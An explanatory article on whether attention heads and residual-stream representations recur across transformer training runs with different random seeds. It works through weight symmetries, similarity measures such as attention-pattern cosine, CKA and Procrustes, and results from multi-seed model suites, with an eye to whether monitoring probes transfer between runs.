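# Which parts of a transformer stay the same across training runs: attention heads, the residual stream and what to monitor

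## Transformers, random seeds and the candidate units

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's weights, or parameters, start as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step until the network predicts text well. Suppose two teams each train a transformer with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. The first team finds that one small component, an attention head in the fifth layer, matters a great deal for a behaviour it wants to monitor. The second team wants to monitor the same behaviour, so it needs to know whether its model also has that head and, if so, where.

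In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that train the same architecture on the same dataset "end up with the same attention heads". If they do, a description of one model's internals applies to every retrained copy. Otherwise, someone has to repeat the search for the relevant heads after each training run, and a monitor built on the first team's head is no use to the second team.

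Test scores can't settle this, because two such models usually perform about equally well. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three 3-billion-parameter runs that differed in their initial weights and data order. But models with similar scores can still answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes and found that accuracy at a given size was generally consistent, with two runs as exceptions. On individual multiple-choice questions, however, the runs agreed with a reference run only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

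### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, an entry in a learned table, and each layer then updates it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream and adds a result back to it, so one layer can pass information to a later one only through the stream.

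A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. Each head first computes an attention pattern, a table of weights showing how much each token takes from itself and from each earlier token. To get those weights, the head derives a "query" from the receiving token's stream and a "key" from each source token's stream, multiplies them together, and rescales the results so that the weights for each receiving token sum to 1. Elhage and colleagues then break the rest into three steps:

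1. From the stream xⱼ of each token j, the head computes a value vector, vⱼ = Wᵥxⱼ.
2. For the receiving token i, it averages those values using the weights in the pattern: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ.
3. It converts the average into a vector of the stream's own width, hᵢ = Wₒrᵢ, and adds that to the stream of token i.

The pattern A determines where a head takes information from, while the matrices Wᵥ and Wₒ separately determine what information it takes and how it writes it. Two heads can therefore have near-identical patterns and still do different things, so a comparison of patterns alone can miss differences between them.

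The other part of the layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Its units are neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

For example, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, an openly published research model with 6.7 billion parameters, has 33 layers with 26 attention heads each, or 858 heads in total. Its residual stream is 3,328 numbers wide, while each head works with vectors of only 128 numbers. Each layer's MLP has 13,312 neurons, four times the width of the stream, for a total of about 439,000 neurons.

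### A head is a part, the stream is a total

Textbooks usually describe attention by stacking the heads' results together and multiplying the stack by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and show that the outcome is identical to running each head alone and adding up the outputs. The update rule for a layer, at each token, is then plain addition:

> stream after the layer = stream before the layer + sum of the head outputs + MLP output

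(In most designs the MLP reads the stream after the heads have added to it, and each part rescales the stream before reading it. Neither detail changes the sum.)

The residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. In the Marin model, the final stream is the sum of 892 terms: the embedding, one output from each of 858 heads, and 33 MLP outputs.

The residual stream is a sum, so it can be the same in two training runs even if the heads contribute to it differently. Suppose a single head adds some vector to the stream in one run, and two heads of the same layer each add half of that vector in another. Every later layer receives exactly the same input in both cases, and the two models behave identically, but no single head in the second model adds the whole vector. This is the basic reason to suspect that the stream recurs across runs more reliably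 than individual heads do. Experiments are needed to settle the question, because training compares the model's predictions with real text and doesn't directly constrain the stream in the middle layers, which could in principle differ between runs as much as the heads do.

The numbering of heads within a layer is also arbitrary, because the layer simply adds their outputs together. The third head of layer five in one run has no particular relation to the third head of layer five in another. The same is true of neurons. Bali and colleagues note that swapping any two units in a hidden layer and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged. Layers run in a fixed sequence, so the second team can reasonably begin its search in the same layer, but it has to recognise the head by what it does.

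The residual stream can vary more freely between runs. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The 17th number in one run's stream therefore needn't correspond to the 17th number in another's, or to any single number there. Two runs can still share a geometry, with the same tokens and contexts lying close together or far apart in the same arrangement, even if their coordinates are unrelated.

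### What a seed changes

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. In the training runs of van der Wal and colleagues, it sets the initial weights and the contents of the training batches. Their code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed produces sequences that appear in no other run, rather than the same sequences in a new order. The architecture, training settings and underlying text are the same in every run.

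*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives some evidence on whether the starting weights or the data order matters more. It measures how far separately trained models disagree in their predictions, using small models that predict text one byte at a time. Runs that differed in both starting weights and data order disagreed only about 4% more, on average, than runs that differed in starting weights alone.

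Data order also matters. The same researchers trained copies that shared their weights up to some point and then saw the remaining data in different orders. Copies that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent runs. For copies that separated after the first 0.5% of training, the fitted curve gives a reduction of only about 8%. Either initial weights or data order alone seems to be enough to produce nearly all the disagreement between independent runs, provided the difference is introduced early. These figures measure disagreement in predictions, not in attention heads or residual streams, and the largest model had 170 million parameters, so it is unclear how far they apply to the internals of larger models. They are still a good reason to count two models as separate training runs only if each started from its own random weights.

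### Features, circuits and the universality hypothesis

Heads and neurons are designed parts of a transformer, but researchers also look for units that nobody designed. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about networks that classify images, introduced much of the vocabulary for these units. It defines a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, that responds to something in the input, such as a curve at a certain angle. A single neuron often corresponds to one feature, but one neuron in the essay's image model responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In a transformer, people use "feature" in the same way for directions in the residual stream.

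They define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Researchers who study transformers tend to use the word more loosely, for a small set of connected components, often attention heads, that is said to carry out one task. Elhage and colleagues found an early example in very small models, where "induction heads" account for much of the ability to pick up patterns from earlier in the text. These heads form only in models with at least two attention layers.

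*Zoom In* also makes the claim that gives the subject its name, universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called this and their two other claims deliberately speculative, and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, of which two survived and the third was badly wrong. Their evidence for universality included curve detectors, which they had found in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. Bali and colleagues restate the hypothesis for language models as the claim that different models trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and circuits.

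Retraining with a new seed is about the easiest test of this hypothesis, because everything else stays fixed. If a circuit doesn't reappear, there is little reason to expect it in a model with a different architecture or different data. Failing the test is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis than passing is for it, since a circuit that reappears could still depend on an architectural choice that all the runs share.

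A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property off a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. They added a penalty for complexity to the probes' training because a flexible enough probe can learn to map even random activations to the right labels. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the stream in readable form, but not whether the model uses it.

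### Models that make the question testable

None of this could be checked without several complete training runs of the same model, which cost a lot and which most developers have no commercial reason to produce. A few groups have released such sets:

| Set | Year | Parameters | Runs at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford GPT-2 runs | 2021 | 124M and 355M | 5 |
| MultiBERTs | 2022 | one size (BERT-base) | 25 |
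| PolyPythias | 2025 | five sizes, 14M to 410M | 10 |
| DataDecide | 2025 | 7M to 1.28B | 3 |
| Marin's Delphi | 2026 | eleven sizes, 447M to 9.7B | 3 |

PolyPythias is the most thorough suite of training runs for models that generate text. It extends Pythia, an earlier open suite with one run per size. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine seeds at each of five sizes, for a total of 45 new runs, and saved every run at 154 points during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses the suite to examine how attention heads come to help with ambiguous words. Its primary analyses use the main release, and an appendix covers the other seeds.

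The two older sets have drawbacks. MultiBERTs has the most runs, but most of them include only the finished model, and BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage at once and doesn't write text from left to right. The Stanford models do write from left to right, with about 600 saved points per run, but one of the larger models has a known fault. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) dropped that seed at both sizes and used the other four.

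Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410M parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and finished with worse scores. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded any run whose loss was clearly above the typical value for its size, which left eight of the ten at 410M and only six at 14M. Anyone comparing the insides of these models has to decide whether to include such runs, because a head's absence from a failed run is weak evidence about healthy ones.

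Larger models trained from multiple seeds arrived in 2026. Marin took inspiration from Pythia for its Delphi models, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues list three seeds at each of eleven sizes, the largest more than twenty times the size of the largest PolyPythia. Comparisons between Delphi sizes are harder to interpret because the amount of training text grows with the model, from about 1.2 billion tokens to 160 billion, whereas every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion. There are very few repeated runs above 10 billion parameters. The biggest pair in their inventory, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 at 671 billion parameters, shares its early training, so the two aren't independent runs.

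The number of seeds matters as much as the size of the models. If a head forms in only half of all training runs, there is a one-in-eight chance that it will appear in all of three runs and be mistaken for universal. With ten runs, the chance is below one in a thousand. Delphi can show that a supposedly universal head is missing from a fairly large model, but the small PolyPythias are still better for estimating how often a head forms.

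## How to tell whether two models have learned the same thing

Two sets of weights can look nothing alike and still compute the same function. A measure of similarity between training runs has to ignore such differences, or it will give two functionally identical models a low score.

### Changes that leave the output alone

The simplest way to change a transformer's weights without changing what it computes is to reorder the heads in a layer or the neurons in an MLP, since their numbering is arbitrary. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million equivalent orderings.

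Training doesn't favour any of these orderings either, because the starting weights of all the heads in a layer come from the same distribution and the training procedure treats the heads alike. Whatever forms in head 3 in one run is therefore equally likely to form in any of the 12 heads in another, so matching heads by number works one time in twelve.

The weights inside each head can also change without changing what the head computes. The attention pattern depends on queries and keys only through their product, (W_q xᵢ)·(W_k xⱼ). Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix M, and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of M, leaves every such product unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a similar change for the value and output matrices. Two heads can therefore compute the same thing with different query vectors, so comparing those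 vectors directly is meaningless. The attention pattern and the combined matrices W_qᵀW_k and W_oW_v stay the same under these changes, so they are safer to compare. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out that some designs restrict which changes are possible. For example, rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so M has to be compatible with those rotations.

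Finally, two models can compute the same function even if the residual stream of one is a rotated version of the other's. Without normalisation layers, any other invertible change of coordinates could also leave the function unchanged. RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, divides the stream by its root-mean-square size. Rotating a vector preserves its size but stretching it along one axis doesn't, so with RMSNorm only rotations, reflections and an overall rescaling leave the function unchanged.

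LayerNorm, the older type, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and both types usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Li and Shen show that neighbouring matrices can absorb both operations exactly, so the coordinates can still be rotated freely. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a trained model with 200 million parameters and a simplified RMSNorm. They applied random rotations to all the relevant matrices, and the loss barely changed from about 3.02. Changing the random seed affected the loss much more.

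### What the Adam optimiser does to the coordinates

A finished model works equally well in any rotated coordinates, but its training may still depend on the choice of coordinates. Plain gradient descent follows the same path in all of them. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, does not, because it scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured kurtosis, which is higher when a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. If the residual stream's features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a token's vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. In their model it was far higher, and a random rotation brought it back to 3. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the high kurtosis to the Adam optimizer.

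In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

It is less clear whether Adam needs its special coordinates. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the parameter space, although some structured rotations do not hurt training. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a variant that rotates each gradient before Adam processes it and then rotates the step back, which reduced kurtosis to about 3 with no loss of performance. So at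 least the extreme coordinates look like a side effect. Other optimisers may not produce them. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that, in a simplified two-matrix model, Muon and Shampoo preserve the rotation symmetry and Adam does not.

Even with Adam, we shouldn't expect coordinate 17 in one run to match coordinate 17 in another, because Adam treats all coordinates alike and their order is still arbitrary. But Adam could make it more likely that coordinate 17 has a counterpart somewhere in the other run. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each coordinate of one model's residual stream, they found the most correlated coordinate in another model, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one of the streams.

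With a 160-million-parameter Pythia model as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after rotation. The original coordinates scored higher in all 12 pairs. A second Pythia trained from another seed matched the reference best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score about as much as the other models' scores. The best rotation found scored far higher than the original coordinates. Individual coordinates therefore recur a little across models, but most of what the two streams share lies in directions that combine coordinates.

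### Five senses of "the same"

Setting aside the arbitrary differences still leaves a question about what "the same head" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows an answer from neurophysiology, where researchers match cell types across animals by their function, timing and connections, among other things. The proposal lists five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

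- **Function:** both parts do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they connect to other parts in the same way. An induction head, for example, works together with a head that attends to the previous token.
- **Configuration:** they occupy the same region of weight space, or have the same geometric arrangement.

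Two models can match in one of these senses but not in another. In Trott's experiment on Pythia seeds, heads that attend to the previous token formed at consistent times but in less consistent layers. Trott considers function the only strictly necessary sense and treats the other four as extra evidence that two parts correspond. That seems right for monitoring too, because a monitor relies on a part that does the same job, and a predictable position mainly makes that part quicker to find.

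Having the same position in weight space is the hardest sense of "the same" to use, because symmetries let a vast number of different weight settings compute the same function. Researchers therefore have to align the two models' weights before comparing them. Li and Shen test the alignment by blending the weights in varying proportions and measuring how far the loss rises above the average of the two original models' losses. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, blending the unaligned weights raised the loss by as much as 6.28. Choosing the reorderings and rotations that made the weights most similar only reduced this to 6.04. Using gradient descent to adjust the rotations and other continuous transformations, with the aim of keeping the blended model's loss low, reduced it to 0.18.

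This is good evidence that the two runs lie close together after some function-preserving change, but it doesn't show that individual heads do the same jobs. The procedure also searched specifically for a low loss, and it worked much less well on OLMo-7B, a larger open model, than on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Comparing attention patterns

An attention pattern has one row and one column per token. Two runs that read the same prompt produce tables with the same layout, so nobody has to align the coordinates first. Bali and colleagues use this to define head stability:

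1. For each prompt, they flatten the patterns of two heads into long vectors a and b and compute the cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).
2. They average the cosine over all the prompts.
3. For a head in one run, they take the highest average among all the heads in the same layer of a second run.
4. They repeat this for every other run and average the results.

The score ignores head order and the freedom inside each head, as it should. It also ignores what information the head moves.

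The cosine has a less obvious problem with short prompts. For example, two heads might behave quite differently on a prompt of n tokens. One spreads its attention evenly, so token i gives a weight of 1/i to each of the i tokens it can attend to. In the other, each token attends only to the previous token, except the first, which has to attend to itself.

In each row, the second head has a single weight of 1, and the first head has 1/i in the same place. Row i therefore adds 1/i to the dot product, and the total is H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The first head's squared weights also add up to 1/i in each row, so its vector has length √H_n. The second head's vector has length √n. The cosine is therefore

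> H_n / (√H_n × √n) = √(H_n / n)

The same method gives 2/n for the previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token, because the two agree only in the first two rows.

| Prompt length | Even spread vs previous token | First token vs previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10 tokens | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 20 tokens | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 50 tokens | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Two heads with almost nothing in common can therefore score 0.68 on five-token prompts. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the drop may come from how the score is calculated, because the baseline score for dissimilar heads falls as prompts get longer.

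Even with longer prompts, cosine similarity can hide differences between heads. If two heads both put 90% of their attention on the first token and the other 10% on different tokens, their cosine similarity is about 0.99 at any reasonable prompt length, though the 10% may be the only part that does anything interesting.

### The cost of picking the best match

Taking the maximum in step 3 also raises scores. Suppose the scores between unrelated heads follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best score will then average 0.54 with 8 independent candidates, 0.58 with 16 and 0.63 with 64, rising only because there are more candidates to choose from. Bali and colleagues saw a small rise of this kind when they let heads match across all layers, and attributed it to the larger pool.

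*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives a general limit for the effect. If unrelated scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum of M comparisons is at most μ + Cσ√(log M) for some constant C. This grows slowly with M, but enough to make an uncorrected comparison between models with 8 and 16 heads per layer unfair.

Best-match search can also match several heads to the same partner. Imagine that three heads in the first run attend to the previous token, but only one head in the second run does. All three match that head with a score of, say, 0.95, so they all look stable, although the second run has no counterpart for two of them. If each partner could be used only once, the other two might score only 0.40, and the average would fall to 0.58. Li and Shen require one-to-one matches, and they compare the combined matrices W_qᵀW_k and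 W_oW_v rather than the attention patterns. Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Best-match search can show whether a given kind of head exists in the other run, but not whether the two layers contain the same set of heads.

### Comparing whole streams with CKA

The residual stream needs a measure that ignores rotation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), is the usual choice. It compares how the two models arrange the same inputs:

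1. Record the stream for n inputs in each model, giving matrices X and Y with one row per input.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry is the dot product of two inputs' vectors in one model.
3. Centre both tables, so that each row and each column averages zero.
4. Compute the cosine between the two centred tables, CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

Rotating X to XQ doesn't change the CKA score, because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Rescaling a whole model doesn't change it either, because the scale cancels in the last step. CKA therefore doesn't depend on which coordinate or direction holds a piece of information, and it doesn't produce a map from one model to the other. Bali and colleagues note that it can also give too low a score if two runs differ by a transformation other than a rotation or a uniform rescaling.

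This is linear CKA. Kernel CKA replaces the dot product in step 2 with another similarity function, often the radial basis function exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which treats inputs as similar only if they are within roughly σ of each other. If σ is far smaller than the typical distance between inputs, each input counts as similar only to itself, so both tables become nearly the identity matrix and CKA approaches 1 whatever the models have learned. A narrow kernel also needs more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared vision models using 30,000 images for kernel CKA with σ = 0.2 and 10,000 for linear CKA, and the kernel scores still varied slightly more.

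Linear CKA also overstates similarity when there are too few inputs. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) traces this bias to comparisons of an input with itself, which give a large value in both models even if the models are unrelated. For pure random noise in d dimensions and a sample of n inputs, the expected score is roughly d / (n + d). Two streams of such noise, each 512 numbers wide, would score about 0.84 on 100 inputs and 0.05 on 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so unrelated models usually score lower than this, but their score can still be substantial.

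*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates this with random matrices of 1,024 samples and between 10 and 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA depended heavily on the number of features, while a debiased version correctly showed no similarity. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a score corrected only for the sampling of inputs is too low when a researcher records only some of a model's neurons. Recording every coordinate of the residual stream avoids this problem.

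Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for almost any measure. They shuffle the inputs of one model so that its rows no longer correspond to the other model's, recompute the score (200 times in their tests), and take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. A raw CKA of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.84 becomes 0.38. If the study reports a maximum over many layers, the score for each shuffle must also be the maximum over those layers.

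Calibrating CKA scores can change conclusions. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether the two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours. Those pairs differ far more than two training runs do, so the result is little evidence about models that differ only in their random seed, but it is a good reason to distrust raw CKA scores from small samples.

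Shuffling the prompts works less well for attention patterns. A head that always attends to the previous token produces the same pattern on any prompt of a given length, so shuffling would not change its score. The scores of the other candidate heads in the layer are probably a more useful baseline.

### A few large directions can decide the score

CKA's other main weakness, which more data won't fix, is that it weights each direction by the square of its variance, so one very large direction can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Suppose two models share a single direction with variance 100, and each also has 500 directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. The numerator is 100² = 10,000 and the denominator is 10,000 + 500, which gives a CKA of 0.95, even though the shared direction accounts for only a sixth of each model's total variance.

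Residual streams have this kind of imbalance. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah describe coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. De Varda and colleagues found that the first token, and a final punctuation mark or special token, often had vectors orders of magnitude longer than the rest. They excluded these tokens, whose similarity scores were inflated as a result. This matters for monitoring because the direction that carries a worrying property may well be a small one, and a high CKA would not show that the second run has it.

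A Procrustes comparison is less exposed. It looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one centred set of activations as close as possible to the other:

> Procrustes distance² = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖²

The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX. The distance depends on the sum of the singular values in Σ, whereas linear CKA depends on the sum of their squares, so large directions count for less in the distance than in CKA. In the example above, with both models scaled to unit size, the corresponding similarity is 100/600, or 0.17, while the CKA is 0.95, and both figures are correct. Bali and colleagues compare the raw stability of heads with the raw CKA of the stream, which is even harder to interpret because the two scores don't share a scale.

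Procrustes also supplies the rotation, which CKA doesn't. But the rotation can fit noise because it has so many adjustable parameters, about 131,000 for a stream 512 numbers wide. Gröger and colleagues confirm that Procrustes scores rise with width in the same way as CKA scores. The sensible precaution is to fit Q on some texts and measure the distance on others.

### Probes and transferred tools

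CKA and Procrustes compare everything in the stream at once. Someone who wants to monitor only one property can instead train a separate probe for it on each run and compare the probes' accuracy on held-out examples. This comparison ignores where the property lies in the stream, so two equally accurate probes can point in unrelated directions. It also doesn't show whether either model uses the property.

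A stricter test takes a tool built on one run and uses it on another. A probe with weight vector w computes w·x on the first model's stream. To use it on the second model, a researcher rotates that model's activations with Q first and leaves w as it was. One reasonable score is the fraction of the useful accuracy that survives:

> (accuracy of the transferred probe − chance) / (accuracy of the second model's own probe − chance)

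If chance is 50%, the second model's own probe gets 90% and the transferred probe gets 80%, then the transferred probe keeps three quarters of the above-chance accuracy. Researchers can run a similar test with steering vectors, which they add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, by measuring behaviour instead of accuracy. This gives some evidence about function, because it tests whether the direction affects the second model's behaviour as well as whether it is readable.

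*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses transfer of this kind to support the strong claim that transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Its experiments run from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, so the claim is untested on large models. The paper also finds that the match holds for activations but not for weights, because a head or an MLP can produce the same output with many different weights.

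Transfer is the closest of these measures to what a monitoring team needs, since it tests the monitor itself. Success on new text is strong evidence that the two runs have learned the same thing. Failure is harder to interpret, because the second run may lack the property or may encode it in a direction that the fitted rotation missed. Training a new probe on the second run helps distinguish these cases, since the probe can work only if the information is there.

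## Attention heads compared across independent training runs

Bali and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained 1,210 small models to find out whether attention heads recur across training runs. They used 26 configurations and trained most of them 50 times each. Heads in the early layers usually had close counterparts in other runs, while heads in the middle layers often had only rough ones.

### The models and the prompts

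Twenty-four of the configurations cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), MLPs or no MLPs, and optimiser (Adam or AdamW). AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly throughout training. The other two copy GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, one with each optimiser.

| | 2, 4 and 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer | 8 or 16 | 12 |
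| Width of the residual stream | 512 | 768 |
| Training text | 2 billion tokens of C4 | 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText |
| Runs per configuration | 50 | 5 |

C4 and OpenWebText are collections of web pages. The models are tiny by current standards. GPT-2 small has about 85 million parameters outside its embedding tables, and the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer has 25 million.

The 12-layer models also differ from the rest in width, training text and tokenizer, so any difference between the 8-layer and 12-layer results could have several causes. Comparisons among the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models have fewer confounding differences. The published settings keep every head 64 numbers wide, so the 16-head models have twice as many attention weights as the 8-head models, and comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the number of heads.

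To compare the heads, the researchers asked ChatGPT for 100 unfinished pieces of text, each 15 to 80 tokens long. They wanted variety, including dialogue, recipe steps, legal clauses and the first lines of computer programs.

A head's stability score is the average similarity between the head and its best match in the same layer of each other run. With about 50 other runs, eight heads per layer and 100 prompts, each head's score uses about 40,000 comparisons between attention patterns. A layer's score is the average of its heads' scores.

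### The dip in the middle layers

In the 8-layer, 8-head model with MLPs, trained with Adam, stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then was higher in each of the last three layers. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Weight decay raised stability but didn't noticeably change the position of the least stable layer.

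Bali and colleagues also measured the gap between each model's most and least stable layers, and found that it is wider in deeper models. Some widening is expected, because a model with more layers has more chances of an extreme score. If every layer's score were a random draw from the same bell curve, the average gap would be 1.1 standard deviations with 2 layers, 2.8 with 8 and 3.3 with 12. But chance doesn't explain why the least stable layer is repeatedly near the middle, so the dip in stability there looks real.

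Very little of the instability can come from heads forming in different layers in different runs. Letting heads match across all layers raised the scores only slightly, and the larger pool of candidates could account for that increase.

This seems to conflict with Trott's finding that heads attending to the previous token form in less consistent layers. But Trott followed one type of head in other models, whereas the stability score averages over every head in a layer. A few heads could well form in different layers from run to run without changing that average much.

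### What a score of 0.70 means

If a head in one run always attends to the previous token, and a head in another run splits its attention equally between the previous token and one other token, their cosine similarity is about 0.71 on a long prompt. A score of 0.70 therefore means roughly that two heads share half their attention.

This score is still well above that of two heads with nothing in common. By the formula in the previous section, a head that spreads its attention evenly and a head that attends only to the previous token would score 0.47 against each other on a 15-token prompt and 0.25 on an 80-token one. Most middle-layer heads seem to have a similar, but not identical, head in the other runs.

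An average match of 0.70 can also mean either that a head matches at about 0.70 in every run, or that it matches at 0.95 in half the runs and 0.45 in the rest. In the second case it is worth searching for the head in each new model, because the search will often succeed, whereas in the first case no run has a good copy. Trott suggests that training may have several "attractors" for previous-token heads, meaning distinct outcomes that different seeds settle into, which would produce the second pattern. Bali and colleagues plot each head's score against each other run separately, which is the right way to distinguish the two cases, but their headline results are averages.

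The averages also give every head in a layer equal weight, although a monitoring team only cares about a few of them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) estimates that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models of up to about 400 million parameters. A related count ranged from about 5% to 27% in three models with around 1 billion active parameters. If similar figures hold for the models of Bali and colleagues, a layer's score mostly describes heads that nobody would monitor. The specialised heads could be more or less stable than the average.

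### Common heads are easier to match

Bali and colleagues report that middle-layer heads are both the least stable and the most distinctive. They compare each head's attention pattern with those of the other heads in the same layer and run, and call the average similarity "commonness". Commonness is lowest in the middle layers, where the heads' patterns are least alike.

The finding about stability may largely follow from the one about commonness, although the two are presented separately. Suppose all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern in two separate runs. Then any head in the first run matches any head in the second, and the layer gets a stability score near 1, even though nobody could say which head corresponds to which. More generally, if the heads in both runs come from the same range of patterns, two heads picked at random from different runs will be about as similar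 as two from the same run. The best match between runs will be at least as close as a random one. Commonness therefore sets a rough floor for stability, and this floor is lowest in the middle layers.

A fairer score would subtract this floor. For each head, a researcher could take s, its average best match in other runs, and b, its best match among the other heads of its own layer, and compute

> (s − b) / (1 − b)

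For example, an early head with s = 0.98 and b = 0.97 would get a corrected score of 0.33, and a middle head with s = 0.70 and b = 0.35 would get 0.54. The early head has a much higher raw score, but the middle head is easier to tell apart from its neighbours in a second run. These numbers are invented, and the real corrected scores could still show a dip.

The problem affects high scores much more than low ones. If another run contained an exact copy of a middle-layer head's pattern, that pair would score 1 however unusual the head was, so a middle-layer average of 0.70 is good evidence that exact copies are often missing. The score of 1.0 in the first layer is weaker evidence that each head there has its own counterpart.

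The distinction will matter more in larger models. Xu reports that many heads in language models above about 100 million parameters attend mostly to the first token, regardless of the text. In Pythia-410M and the models with around 1 billion active parameters, at least 70% of heads do this, although none of them are in the first two layers. Any two of these heads match almost perfectly, so a large model could show high raw stability in its middle layers even if its useful heads are no easier to find again in another run.

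### Why longer prompts lower the score

The sharp fall in stability on longer prompts comes from a separate test. Bali and colleagues took 20 texts of 50 words each and cut each one down to its first 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 words. (They describe these lengths as tokens, but their rule counts pieces of text between spaces, and most models split some words into several tokens.)

Cutting the same texts to different lengths keeps the content fixed and makes the result easier to interpret. In a model that processes text from left to right, later words can't affect how earlier ones attend, so the attention pattern for the 5-word prompt is exactly the top left corner of the pattern for the 50-word prompt. Two heads agree equally well on the short prompt and in that corner of the long one, so the whole fall in the score comes from the added rows.

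Those rows might lower the score because heads really differ more later in a text, or only because chance agreement falls with each row. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads match exactly there, whereas the fiftieth can attend to fifty tokens.

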